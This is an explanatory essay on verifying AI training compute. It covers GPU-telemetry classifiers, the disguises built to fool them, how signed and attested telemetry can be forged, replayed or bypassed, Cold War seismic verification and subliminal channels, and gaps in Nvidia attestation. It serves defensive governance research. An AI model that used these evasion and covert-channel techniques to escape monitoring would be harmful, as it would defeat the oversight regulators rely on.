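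The runs in the collection are small compared with those on a frontier cluster. None used more than eight GPUs, all in one machine, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. The collection also lacked inference for many users at once, which is the main business of a commercial AI service and so the work that a detector most needs to avoid flagging as training. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that publicly funded clusters could fill such gaps by publishing labelled telemetry from their own runs. It proposes starting with Switzerland's Alps, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and trains an open model whose developers have no reason to hide their work.

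### Disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised disguises that targeted the detector's current weaknesses, then retrained it on the new examples. This produced 20 families of disguise. After training on examples of a family, the forest detected that family 100% of the time. A real evader would probably try something new, so it is more informative to train the forest without one family and then measure how often it detects that family.

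| Round | Broad class of disguise | Detection by the previous version | Detection after retraining, with the tested family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes in how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Lower memory use, or imitation of non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training made to resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of earlier methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
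| 4, several GPUs | Training spread across GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The average detection rate was 95.2% for the 18 families that did not depend on knowing the classifier, and 92.2% for all 20. These averages are easy to confuse with the accuracy across the whole collection. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) gives 98.2% as the average for disguises left out of the examples, but the correct figure is 92.2%.

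Even the correct average overstates how well the detector would work against an evader, because an evader does not pick a disguise at random. Detection was below 90% for five of the 20 families, and it was 59% for one family from the first round. An evader who found that family would have a much lower than 95% chance of being detected, even without inside knowledge.

The multi-GPU results matter most for rules on large training runs. The forest detected all four multi-GPU families at least 99.6% of the time, which Rahman and Tajdari attribute to the distinctive way GPUs exchange data while training together. They expect this to hold for clusters of many machines but have not tested it. All their disguises also used PyTorch, a standard programming framework. An evader who writes lower-level code for the GPU would have finer control over what the chip does.

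The worst result, 42.6%, came from an evader who knew the classifier and was doing a light form of fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of an existing model. Nobody creates a frontier model that way, so the result matters little for a cap on training compute. It is much more relevant to a treaty that halts further training of a dangerous model, because such a treaty may forbid even light modifications.

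Disguising training also adds expense, which Rahman and Tajdari argue would make it uneconomic at frontier scale. Gargiulo and Kulp, who detect training with an external current probe, tested four disguises on one GPU and found that they slowed training by 28% to 69%. An evader would therefore need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips or as much time. That might deter a company in a commercial race, but a government that badly wanted the model could accept the delay or buy the extra chips.

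### What a 3% error rate means for 10,000 GPUs

In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that only run inference, a detector that wrongly flags 3.06% of windows would flag about 306 chips every half-minute. A day has 2,880 half-minutes, so even if windows don't overlap, the detector would check 28.8 million of them and raise about 880,000 false flags daily.

If 100 of the chips are training without any disguise, the detector flags about 99 of them in each half-minute, along with 303 chips that are not training. About three in four flags are therefore false. The rarer training is in the monitored data centre, the larger the share of false flags. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, where more than half of the runs were training, 97% of the flags were correct.

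Inspectors could not follow up hundreds of thousands of flags. The verifier could require a higher probability before flagging a window, but would then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a sensitive setting and a cloud company to prefer one that rarely flags its customers.

Combining flags over time achieves much more. Suppose the verifier acts only when a chip has five flagged windows in a row, and suppose that errors in different windows are independent. For a chip doing inference, the chance that any given five windows are all flagged is

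0.0306^5 ≈ 0.000000027.

Across 28.8 million windows, this produces less than one false alarm a day. A chip that trained openly would set off the alarm in about three minutes on average. Even if the detector flagged only 42.6% of a disguised run's windows, it would flag five in a row after about an hour.

Detectors that use external sensors also combine evidence from several time windows. The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) raises an alarm only when it has flagged three of five consecutive windows. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) accumulate weak evidence from five-minute windows over a day. In their simulations, this caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they found, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

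Independence is an optimistic assumption, however, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that a real facility's false alarms may be correlated. An inference service that resembles training for half a minute will probably still resemble it for the next. When they tested a classifier published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings, it labelled every window of one permitted job as training. The job was the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. Checking more consecutive windows would not have cleared that chip, and 10,000 chips doing the same job would all have set off alarms. The verifier would have to investigate once, establish that the job was harmless and add it to the detector's examples.

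Rahman and Tajdari report both the 3.06% false-positive rate and 100% accuracy on new runs of undisguised work, which leaves some doubt about how scattered their detector's errors are. Both figures can be right if the 100% counts whole runs and the errors are spread thinly among them, in which case combining windows would work very well. Both can also be right if the 100% comes from a version built without disguised examples, which would have been less likely to flag anything.

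Missed detections raise the same issue. A detection rate of 42.6% could mean that the detector flags about two-fifths of the windows in every disguised run, or that it flags some runs constantly and others hardly ever. In the second case, an evader would choose the kind of run that it hardly ever flags. A regulator would need results for whole runs, lasting days, before it could promise a particular detection rate.

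### Three conditions on the hardware

All of these figures depend on the readings being true. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that if the operator can forge or replay the readings, no improvement to the classifier would help. When the operator owns the chips, Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore hold only if the telemetry is tamper-resistant, the channel is authenticated and the classifier is secure. Their paper outlines what a hardware-enabled mechanism would have to provide to meet each condition.

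Tamper-resistant telemetry requires a protected read path from the counters to the monitoring software. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that an isolated and attested area on the GPU could read the counters where they leave the firmware, or that the values could pass only through firmware that secure boot has checked.

To provide the authenticated channel, the chip must also sign the telemetry with a key rooted in its hardware and bind each message to a nonce. Rahman and Tajdari add a limit on how often the chip will sign, which would make it harder for an operator to stockpile signed messages.

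Finally, the monitoring software must attest to its own identity. The attestation has to cover the program that collects the readings, the code that turns them into 166 numbers, and the classifier's parameters. An operator who could change the code that calculates the numbers could give the classifier false inputs without changing the classifier itself.

A single five-field message from a chip to the verifier could meet the channel's requirements. In this example, the chip is secretly training at 650 watts.

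| Field | Example | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | GPU 48213 | The registry contains a public key for this chip |
| Message counter | 71,904 | The number is exactly one higher than in the chip's last message |
| Nonce | A long random number | It matches the value that the verifier sent for this window |
| Readings | 30 rows of nine values, with power near 650 watts | The classifier estimates whether the chip was training |
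| Signature | A short string calculated from all the other fields | It is valid under the registered public key |

The chip has to sign all the fields together with one signature. If it signed the nonce and the readings separately, the operator could combine today's nonce with last week's readings. The message counter exposes deletions, like the certificate count that Baker and colleagues propose. If message 71,905 follows 71,903, then 71,904 is missing. The counter must keep its value through a power cut.

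The message is small because its readings are only 270 numbers, or about a kilobyte. If 10,000 chips each sent one message every 30 seconds, they would produce less than half a megabyte a second. *RFC 9711*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a standard format for such messages called the Entity Attestation Token, a signed set of statements about a device's state and characteristics. A short example in a draft of that standard, IETF's *EAT* (2024), contains a nonce, a device identifier, the manufacturer's number, and the name and version of the software. A telemetry message would add the message counter and the readings.

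If the classifier runs on the operator's premises, the message can carry the classifier's output instead of the readings. The message must then also include a fingerprint of the monitoring software and its parameters, which the verifier compares with the fingerprint of the approved version.

### What the verifier sees when a condition fails

If the read path is unprotected, the operator can change a power reading from 650 watts to 250 before the chip signs the message, and adjust the other eight counters to match. The verifier receives a message from the right chip, with the next sequence number, the current nonce and a valid signature. The approved classifier labels these readings as inference, which is correct for the values it received. The verifier can't detect the change from this message or by requesting more, because the operator can alter those in the same way.

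Only evidence from outside the chip could show that its telemetry was false. Rahman and Tajdari compared a GPU's own power readings with those of a smart plug during 49 runs on a desktop computer. For ordinary workloads, power at the wall rose by about 0.97 watts for each additional watt the GPU reported. A chip that reported 250 watts while drawing 650 would break that relation. In *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a project proposal on the funding site Manifund, Rahman acknowledges that weaknesses in Nvidia's libraries and in the host's operating system could let an evader falsify the telemetry. Rahman plans to add sensors for magnetic fields, heat and sound.

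Monfared and colleagues look for a substitute that needs neither trusted firmware nor trusted counters. They measure timing and memory behaviour while the GPU computes, which gives statistical signs of how heavily it is being used. Rahman and Tajdari regard that work as complementary to theirs because it shows what a verifier can still learn after the read path has failed, while their classifier needs the nine counters to be genuine.

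An unauthenticated channel allows a different kind of deception. The training chip correctly reports 650 watts, but the operator's network discards that message and delivers one from a chip that is serving customers. The verifier receives genuine inference telemetry, so even a careful analyst would not find the inconsistencies between power, temperature and clock speed that might expose falsified numbers.

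Partial protection of the channel leaves gaps. If messages are signed but have no nonce or counter, the operator can replay messages the training chip sent during a week when it did inference. If messages have a nonce but no device identity, a neighbouring chip can answer for the training chip. The verifier might then notice that two chips had sent identical readings, but an operator with thousands of chips on similar work could supply a different recording for each.

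If the monitoring software is unattested and runs on the operator's premises, the operator can alter it to send the verifier a false verdict, even when the readings are accurate and the channel is secure. A cautious operator would raise the threshold for reporting training instead of suppressing every flag, so that the monitor still produced an occasional flag and appeared to be working. The verifier can avoid this risk by running the classifier on its own machines, but it still has to trust the software that collects the readings.

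A monitor that never raises an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the operator is complying. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with work that the verifier knows to be training. In one experiment, Kimpson's working monitor flagged every window of such training, while a faulty one that had missed all the hidden training flagged 0.17% of them. But when Kimpson corrupted the recordings that set the monitor's threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of openly conducted training and completely missed a disguised run, so the test training has to resemble the disguises that worry the verifier. Testing also cannot replace attestation, because a malicious substitute for the monitor could behave properly whenever it detected a test.

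### Altering the classifier and knowing it

Attestation prevents the operator from changing the classifier, but it does not keep the classifier secret. An operator who knows its code and parameters can leave the approved software in place and look for a way to disguise training so that the classifier misses it.

In the fifth round of Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, the evader knew how the previous version of the detector worked but could not alter it. Some disguises reduced that version's detection rate to 6%. After retraining on other disguises from the same round, the detector caught 43% to 87% of the ones it had not seen. An operator who can replace the classifier can reduce detection to zero without any disguise. Protecting the classifier's integrity is therefore more important than keeping it secret, although a classifier that everyone can read is clearly easier to evade.

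Rahman and Tajdari describe the fifth round as "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline*, another post on LessWrong, objects that a treaty would involve no theft, because states that distrust each other would insist on inspecting the classifier as a condition of the agreement. For treaties, this objection seems right. A state has good reason to refuse to run a rival's secret program beside its most valuable models, since the program might do more than detect training. Under a treaty, we should therefore expect the results of the fifth round. The 95.2% average applies only where the verifier can keep its classifier secret, as a cloud company can when it monitors tenants by running the classifier on its own machines.

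Attestation could in principle combine integrity with secrecy, since a fingerprint identifies a program without revealing its code. The operator could confirm that an approved program was running without being able to read it. But the operator would have to trust whoever approved the program, and rival states may not have anyone they both trust to do that.

The LessWrong post proposes publishing the algorithm and keeping only the sampling secret. The verifier would choose at random which chips to measure and when, and would draw a new schedule for each audit. An evader who knew the algorithm but not the schedule would have to maintain its disguise, and bear the overhead, on every chip all the time. Secret sampling would not help against a disguise that added little overhead and worked in every measurement window.

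The other possible response is to retrain the detector. It caught all of the fifth-round disguises once its training examples included them, so a stolen copy loses much of its value when the verifier issues a new version. Under a treaty that gives both sides access to the detector, the evader would receive the new version too. Rahman and Tajdari leave for further rounds the question of whether repeated retraining eventually makes the detector robust, or whether an evader who can read it will always find another gap.

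## Signed data from seismic stations under a nuclear test ban

The problem of trusting a measuring device on a suspect's premises long predates AI governance. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union considered a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Each side could watch for underground tests with seismometers, which record ground movement, if some of them stood on the other side's territory. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on making the data from such instruments trustworthy.

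Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) sums up nearly two decades of work at Sandia. It calls the country where the sensor stands the host, and the country that receives its data the monitor. (The host of a GPU, by contrast, is a computer.) The paper presumes that both parties are deceitful. The host might want to falsify the data to hide an explosion, and the monitor might want to fabricate evidence of a test or use the sensor for spying.

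### A seismometer set in concrete

*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the seismometers' physical protection. Engineers fit them into a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. Vibrations from any attempt to dig or drill towards the instruments would very probably show up in the data. Random inspections provide a further check.

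The concrete does not protect the readings once they leave the hole. The host could cut the cable and feed in false data, so the monitor needs a way to recognise messages that came from the package. One method is to add an expected pattern to each reading and encrypt the two together. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of a 48-bit message followed by 16 zeros. The monitor decrypts each message it receives and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros. A forger without the key can do no better than send random strings, each with a 1 in 65,536 (2^16) chance of passing. An old message would still pass, so each reading also needs a date or a serial number, much as a chip's telemetry message does.

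### Why the host wanted to read everything

Encryption protected the monitoring country, but it prevented the host country from reading the data leaving its territory. This problem was public by 1978, when *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* (Adleman and Rivest, 1978) discussed a plan to bury American seismographs in Russian soil. The paper noted that if the United States encrypted the transmissions, Russia could not be sure that they contained only seismic readings and no "spy" data. A sealed package built abroad might contain other sensors.

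Arms-control specialists use *authentication* for giving the monitor confidence that the equipment and its data are genuine, and *certification* for giving the host confidence that the equipment is safe to install and reveals only what the treaty allows. Encrypting the readings helped the United States with authentication but made certification harder for the Soviet Union.

Giving the Soviet Union the key would have let it forge messages as well as read them, because a conventional cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Adleman and Rivest describe an earlier proposal for a compromise that used a conventional cipher. The Soviet Union would record the encrypted transmissions, and at the end of each month the United States would hand over that month's key. The Soviet Union could then confirm that the messages had contained only what the two sides had agreed.

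According to Adleman and Rivest, the people involved considered a month too long to wait, and handing over keys more often would have made managing them unacceptably risky. A shorter delay would not have solved the problem either. Simmons considers a version in which the monitor reveals the key straight after each message. The host still has to trust the monitor until the key arrives, and if the message did contain secrets, they have already left the country.

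Public-key cryptography, which Diffie and Hellman introduced in 1976, removed the need for a delay because it uses different keys for encrypting and decrypting. In Adleman and Rivest's scheme, the United States generates a pair of keys, seals the encrypting key inside the seismograph and gives the decrypting key to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union can then read and check each message before forwarding it, but cannot forge one. The encrypting key serves as the private key of a digital signature, and the decrypting key as the public key.

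To check a message properly, the host must decrypt it and then, as Simmons describes the procedure, confirm that it contains exactly what the host already knows it should contain. For seismic data, the host would need an independent measurement of the same ground movement, perhaps from its own seismometer nearby. Without one, it could not tell whether a plausible series of numbers recorded how the ground had moved.

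### Proving a violation to a third party

Suppose the station's data show an explosion, the Soviet Union denies it, and the United States takes the record to a neutral government. Under the monthly scheme, both sides have the key by then. The neutral government can decrypt the record and find the 16 zeros, but this proves only that the record was made with the key. It might have come from the sensor or from an American official who wanted to accuse the Soviet Union. The data would therefore convince only the United States, which knows that it did not forge them.

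A public-key signature helps settle the dispute only if neither side can use the private key outside the sensor. In Adleman and Rivest's scheme, the United States generates both keys, so it could keep a copy of the private one and sign fake data showing an explosion. A government might also try to disown a genuine record. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the example of a party that disavows a signed message by saying that the official responsible for it had defected and the signature was therefore a forgery.

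The designers had the package generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official would ever hold the private key and be able to defect with it. For the signatures they chose RSA, a public-key system that Rivest and Adleman had helped to invent. Older military methods assume that the sender and receiver trust each other. They also use up secret key material with every message, which would have been awkward for a station producing about 10^8 bits, or 12 megabytes, a day.

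Whichever side builds the package, the other will suspect hidden functions. Several of the proposed protocols addressed this with a method called cut and choose, in which one side builds several identical devices and the other dismantles a sample of them before accepting one for use. Suppose the monitor delivers ten devices and the host picks nine at random to take apart. If the monitor has doctored two or more, the host will dismantle at least one of them. If it has doctored only one, the host has a 9 in 10 chance of dismantling it. The host detects the fraud only if it recognises a doctored device when it takes one apart, which is easier with a simple device.

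Simmons's 1988 paper goes further by combining two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. For example, the package could contain one signing unit from each state and attach both signatures to every reading. The neutral government would accept a record only if both were valid. The United States could not have forged the Soviet signature, so the Soviet Union could not dismiss the record by claiming that an American key had leaked. A third country could add its own signing unit. According to Simmons, an undetectable forgery would require all the parties to collude, and no party acting alone could weaken the others' confidence in the data. None of the data would have to be kept secret from any participant.

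Simmons calls the result a complete technical solution, but assumes from the start that a suitable measuring system exists and that the parties can cheat only by manipulating its data. If the host isolated a seismometer from the surrounding rock, the package would still produce valid signatures for the seismometer's quiet readings.

### Information hidden in a signature

A host can read every message, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether other information is leaving the country. Simmons discovered this while studying a different scheme, in which the United States was the host.

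*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) dates the scheme to 1978. The United States wanted to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. Trucks would move 100 missiles around the field, sometimes carrying a dummy load instead, so that a surprise attack would have to destroy all 1,000 silos. A sealed Soviet device in each silo would report whether a missile was present, with a signature that the United States could not forge.

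Each report had to contain just one bit of information, "missile" or "no missile". If a device could secretly send ten extra bits, enough to number 1,024 silos, the Soviet Union could work out which silo had sent each report, defeating the purpose of the trucks.

Simmons found that the signature itself can hide information. In some signature schemes, one message can have many valid signatures. In Simmons's simplest example there are two, and the sender uses the first to mean 0 and the second to mean 1. The host finds that the signature is valid and the message is exactly what the parties agreed, but the intended receiver, who knows how to tell the two signatures apart, learns one more bit. Simmons named this a subliminal channel.

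In the earliest version, each hidden bit reduced the protection against forgery by one bit. Hiding ten bits in the message with 16 zeros would leave six bits of protection, raising a forger's chance of success from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 64. Digital signature schemes published soon afterwards removed this tradeoff because their signatures had spare capacity. Simmons showed that a sender could use it to hide a message as long as the open one without making forgery easier for anyone who did not share the secret.

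Many of these schemes use a new random number for each signature, which gives the signer a choice that the host cannot observe. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues explain in *The Newton Channel* that a signer can try random numbers until part of the signature matches the bits to be hidden. Hiding ten bits takes about a thousand attempts, and each further bit doubles that number. A device that reported regularly could leak its location a few bits at a time.

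Simmons's larger channels require the receiver to know the signing key, which would also let the receiver forge signatures. That is a real drawback for a monitor that wants to persuade third parties. Anderson and colleagues found a method that reveals only part of the key, with each bit of hidden capacity reducing the key's secrecy by one bit.

The host therefore has reason to be suspicious even when it finds no evidence of cheating. Simmons showed that detecting a subliminal channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher. Having the package generate its own key does not remove the problem, because the monitor may have written the program that chooses the random numbers.

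Klaus Schmeh retells the story in *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (ScienceBlogs, 2018). The defence company TRW had developed the silo scheme with the US National Security Agency (NSA), and experts had approved it before Simmons saw it. The NSA accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the scheme, which Simmons attributed to its high cost rather than to the flaw. Some of the background is uncertain. Schmeh relied on an account Simmons wrote about twenty years later, and one of Schmeh's readers suspected that the missile was really the MX Peacekeeper.

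The NSA had a point about prevention. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a deterministic scheme such as RSA, in which the signer chooses no random number. If a message has only one valid signature, the signature can't carry any information beyond the message itself. For the silos, this would have kept hidden information out of the signature, since the message was a single bit that the United States already knew.

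A doctored seismometer could hide information in the faintest digits of the 12 megabytes of readings it sends each day, where a small alteration looks like ordinary background vibration. Comparing those readings with the host's own seismometer would not expose this, because two instruments a few metres apart never agree exactly. The host therefore has to examine how the device is built as well as what it sends.

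A later missile treaty did not rely on signed reports. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how the Soviet Union could name 20 silos, which the United States would uncap for Soviet satellites to inspect. If 100 of 1,000 silos contained missiles, a random sample of 20 would reveal two on average. If the United States had secretly doubled the number of missiles, the sample would reveal four on average. One inspection is weak evidence, but repeated inspections would distinguish the two cases, and the United States would not have to accept a foreign device in its silos.

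### The stations that operate today

The International Monitoring System (IMS) is the network of stations that watches for violations of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the network protects its data.

A station's equipment is kept in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that detects intrusion. At seismic stations, the switch's status travels in the same data stream as the readings, so hiding a break-in would require falsifying signed data. A security token, a small device for holding keys, generates the station's key pair internally. The public key goes to a certificate authority, and published lists show when each certificate was valid.

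The station signs each block of data. The International Data Centre in Vienna checks the signature, and national data centres can check it too, so no state has to take another's word that the data are authentic. If a signature fails, the International Data Centre does not use the data to detect events. A host country could exploit this rule by corrupting a station's signatures so that its data go unused, but the failures would be conspicuous.

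The stations also authenticate the commands they receive, including orders to calibrate an instrument. This matters as much as protecting the readings, because a false calibration command could make the station understate ground movements while signing the results as usual.

Besides signatures, the system relies on analysts, who look for sudden changes in a station's background readings and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. These checks are the main protection against the gap in Simmons's assumptions. A host that muffled one seismometer would have to explain why the station had gone quiet and why stations in other countries had recorded an earthquake or explosion that it had missed. The comparison is weakest for an explosion so small that only the nearest station could detect it.

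The stations sign their data with ECDSA, which normally uses a new random number for each signature. In principle, that number could carry hidden information of the kind Simmons found. The danger is smaller than in the missile field because the stations' locations are public.

### Cameras and seals in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the same problem inside nuclear plants, where its equipment runs for weeks or months with no inspector present. The IAEA has reported using more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals around the world. A typical task is to record the refuelling of a reactor, which can take weeks. The cameras either send their data securely to the IAEA as they record, or store it until an inspector visits.

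A modern IAEA camera signs its pictures close to the image sensor, inside a housing that shows if someone has tampered with it. The inspector later checks the signature, but this check cannot detect a photograph of an undisturbed room placed in front of the lens. The IAEA can reduce this risk by installing several cameras with different views, since the plant would then have to fake a consistent scene for all of them.

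In the most radioactive areas, the IAEA has to use analogue cameras, which cannot sign their signals. The signals travel along a cable to equipment elsewhere, and an intruder could splice a different signal into that cable. The usual defence is to run the cable through a conduit that shows damage. Rocchi, of the IAEA, describes an alternative that the agency began testing in 2013, a commercial chip that monitors the wiring for changes in real time. The chip protects the connection between the camera and the first equipment that can sign the signal.

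Seals show whether anyone has opened a container or moved a piece of equipment between inspections. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, inspectors use about 20,000 metal seals a year, each only once. The inspector removes the seal and returns it to the agency, where specialists check that it is the original and that nobody has tampered with it. Inspectors can check the fibre-optic COBRA seal more quickly. Each one has a unique pattern, which the inspector photographs after installing the seal. On later visits, the inspector photographs it again and compares the two images on site.

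All these measures are for authentication. To certify the same camera, the plant and its government would have to be satisfied that it is safe to install, that it records only the agreed area, and that nobody else can obtain the pictures. Encrypting the camera's messages in transit helps with the last requirement, but it can also revive the Soviet objection to the seismographs, because a plant that cannot decrypt the messages cannot confirm what they contain.

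Both kinds of confidence are harder to provide when several organisations share an instrument. *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12* (Baldwin, 2016) examines how users can trust an unattended measurement of spent nuclear fuel on its way to disposal. This may be the last measurement possible before a plant seals the fuel in its final container. The plant's operator, the national regulator, the European safeguards authority Euratom and the IAEA may all want the result, and any of them might have a reason to alter it.

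If the organisations all held the same secret key, each could forge readings and blame another. A public-key signature lets one instrument sign readings that everyone else can check, as at the seismic stations. But the organisations share physical access to the instrument, so each must treat the others as possible intruders inside the locked area. They must also decide in advance whether everyone may see the full measurement, because a signature does not keep the data private.

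## What current Nvidia data-centre chips can prove about themselves

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already have several of the protections that seismic stations and IAEA cameras use. Each chip holds its own signing key, runs only approved firmware and can answer a nonce with a signed statement. Nvidia offers these features as part of confidential computing, which lets a customer rent a computer without having to trust the company that owns it. A verifier would instead use them to find out what the owner is doing.

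The customer's work runs in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer, and one server can run several. Normally, the server's administrators and the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, can read each machine's memory. Recent Intel and AMD processors can encrypt that memory so that neither can read it. Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the Blackwell generation.

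Nvidia keeps much of the design secret. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed what they could by intercepting messages between an H100 and its software and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. Nvidia's own accounts conflict about which processor inside the GPU handles attestation, with a company talk identifying one and the patents another.

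### From the key to the signed report

The factory burns a unique device key into fuses on each chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.

Secure boot comes next. When the GPU starts, code in permanent memory checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware, and on some boards a separate chip also checks it. The driver, the software through which a computer controls its GPU, then supplies firmware for the GPU's main control processor. The GPU checks Nvidia's signature on this firmware too before running it. According to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware also prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

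Secure boot controls which firmware may run, and measured boot, which happens in parallel, records what did run. The GPU calculates hashes of its firmware and selected settings and stores them in 64 records. Hashing every register and all of the memory would capture more of the GPU's state, but the amount of data would be enormous and Nvidia would have no practical way to work out the expected values.

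The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key rather than the device key. It derives this second key pair from the secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware results in a different key. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Above that certificate are four more, for the individual chip, the Nvidia authority that issued its identity, the GPU model and Nvidia's root key. The verifier follows the chain up to its own copy of the root certificate, because a corrupted driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

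The verifier then sends a nonce, and the GPU returns it with the 64 records, all signed with the attestation key. The verifier downloads Nvidia's list of expected values for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares the records with it. If they match, the customer can allow the GPU to start work.

Data still travels between the processor and the GPU over wiring that the server's owner can tap. The driver and the GPU therefore agree on a shared secret during start-up and use it to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. An H100 has 44 of these keys. The encryption also includes a running count, so a replayed message fails.

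The GPU also blocks most other routes from the host to its memory and controls. Gu and colleagues tested this by trying to read all 4.2 million locations in an H100's control space. With confidential mode off, 7.94% returned a value, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, with it on. Gu and colleagues call on Nvidia to explain what these do, since no public documentation describes them.

Large AI jobs need many GPUs. Traffic between the GPUs in a server is unencrypted on Hopper, but Blackwell encrypts it, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes. One confidential virtual machine can use at most eight GPUs, so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need at least 1,250 virtual machines, and the verifier would have to check a report from each GPU and each virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*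 describes similar attestation for the company's newer network cards and switches, which would let a verifier also check the equipment between servers.

### No activity counter in the signed report

After checking a report, Nvidia's software produces a list of results, which Nvidia's *GPU Claims* sets out in full. The current version has 31 entries for each GPU. Most record whether a particular certificate, signature or file passed its check, and the rest describe the chip and its state. None gives the chip's power draw, memory use or number of operations.

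| What a verifier might want to know | What the GPU's attestation provides |
|---|---|
| Which chip is this? | Its model and a unique identifier, backed by the certificate chain |
| Which firmware is it running? | Version numbers, and whether the hashes match Nvidia's expected values |
| Is the report new? | Whether the nonce matches |
| How has the owner configured it? | Whether secure boot and the debugging functions are on |
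| How hard has it been working? | Nothing |
| Was it training a model? | Nothing |
| What did it do last week? | Nothing |

The 64 records behind these results contain hashes of firmware and settings. A verifier can compare a hash with an expected value, but cannot recover a missing reading, such as 650 watts, from it.

Confidential mode also makes detailed telemetry harder to obtain. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU disables its performance counters in this mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the customer is doing. The CounterSEVeillance attack used such counters to extract secrets from a confidential virtual machine. A separate mode for software developers keeps the encryption and leaves the counters on, and the attestation report shows when a GPU is in that mode. A regulator who wanted the counters would have to give up some of the confidentiality that makes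 attestation attractive to operators.

Rahman and Tajdari's detector uses coarser readings, such as power and temperature, which reach the host through the driver. The GPU's attestation does not cover that driver. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that the GPU still passed every check with a modified driver loaded. The reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its own firmware, including the firmware the driver loads, but does not check the driver directly. An altered driver could therefore report 250 watts for a chip drawing 650, and the GPU would still pass attestation.

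The processor's attestation can close this gap because the driver is part of the virtual machine, where the processor can measure it. A monitoring program in the same virtual machine could then collect the readings, add the verifier's nonce and sign the result. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) proposes something similar for companies that serve models to the public. These companies would run approved software that records the computing resources behind each answer and regularly adds a summary to a tamper-evident log. An auditor could confirm that this software was in place without reading users' conversations. O'Gara and colleagues would also connect secure meters directly to the protected area where such a program runs.

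Neither arrangement is a standard function of the chips. The first needs no new hardware, so it could be available much sooner. But it depends on the security of both the processor and the GPU, and on the monitoring program continuing to run as approved.

### Software can change after the measurement

Gloria Z wrote the essay during a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. The essay is broadly optimistic about confidential computing but identifies two gaps between what cloud customers need and what a treaty would need. The first is that the processor measures a virtual machine's software when the virtual machine starts.

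Suppose the approved software includes a monitor that logs every job. An operator starts the software, passes attestation, and then exploits a flaw in the operating system to replace the monitor with a version that skips some jobs. The processor's record of the launch remains correct, so a new report would still contain the approved hash, even if it were requested with a new nonce.

The launch measurement can also be incomplete. Programs often read settings from outside their own code, and one of these might turn logging off. If the measurement leaves that setting out, the operator can pass attestation while running the approved program with logging off. Gloria Z thinks such omissions may be the most likely way for attestation to fail, and cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security company Trail of Bits, which heavily emphasized them.

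Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, has a partial remedy. Its launch measurement includes a settings file and a small program that runs before anything else. This program enforces the settings, collects attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the report that the processor signs. Developers can also leave out features that would let someone alter the system later, such as remote logins and tools for installing software. These steps leave fewer ways to interfere, but a flaw in the remaining code could still let an attacker in. When someone finds such a flaw, the verifier has to stop accepting the affected version.

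The GPU's own firmware is less exposed, since the hardware is supposed to keep it unchanged until a reset. But the same approved version is used whether the GPU is running a chatbot, a climate model or a forbidden training run, so a verifier who confirms the version learns very little about the workload.

### One attested job and the rest of the machine

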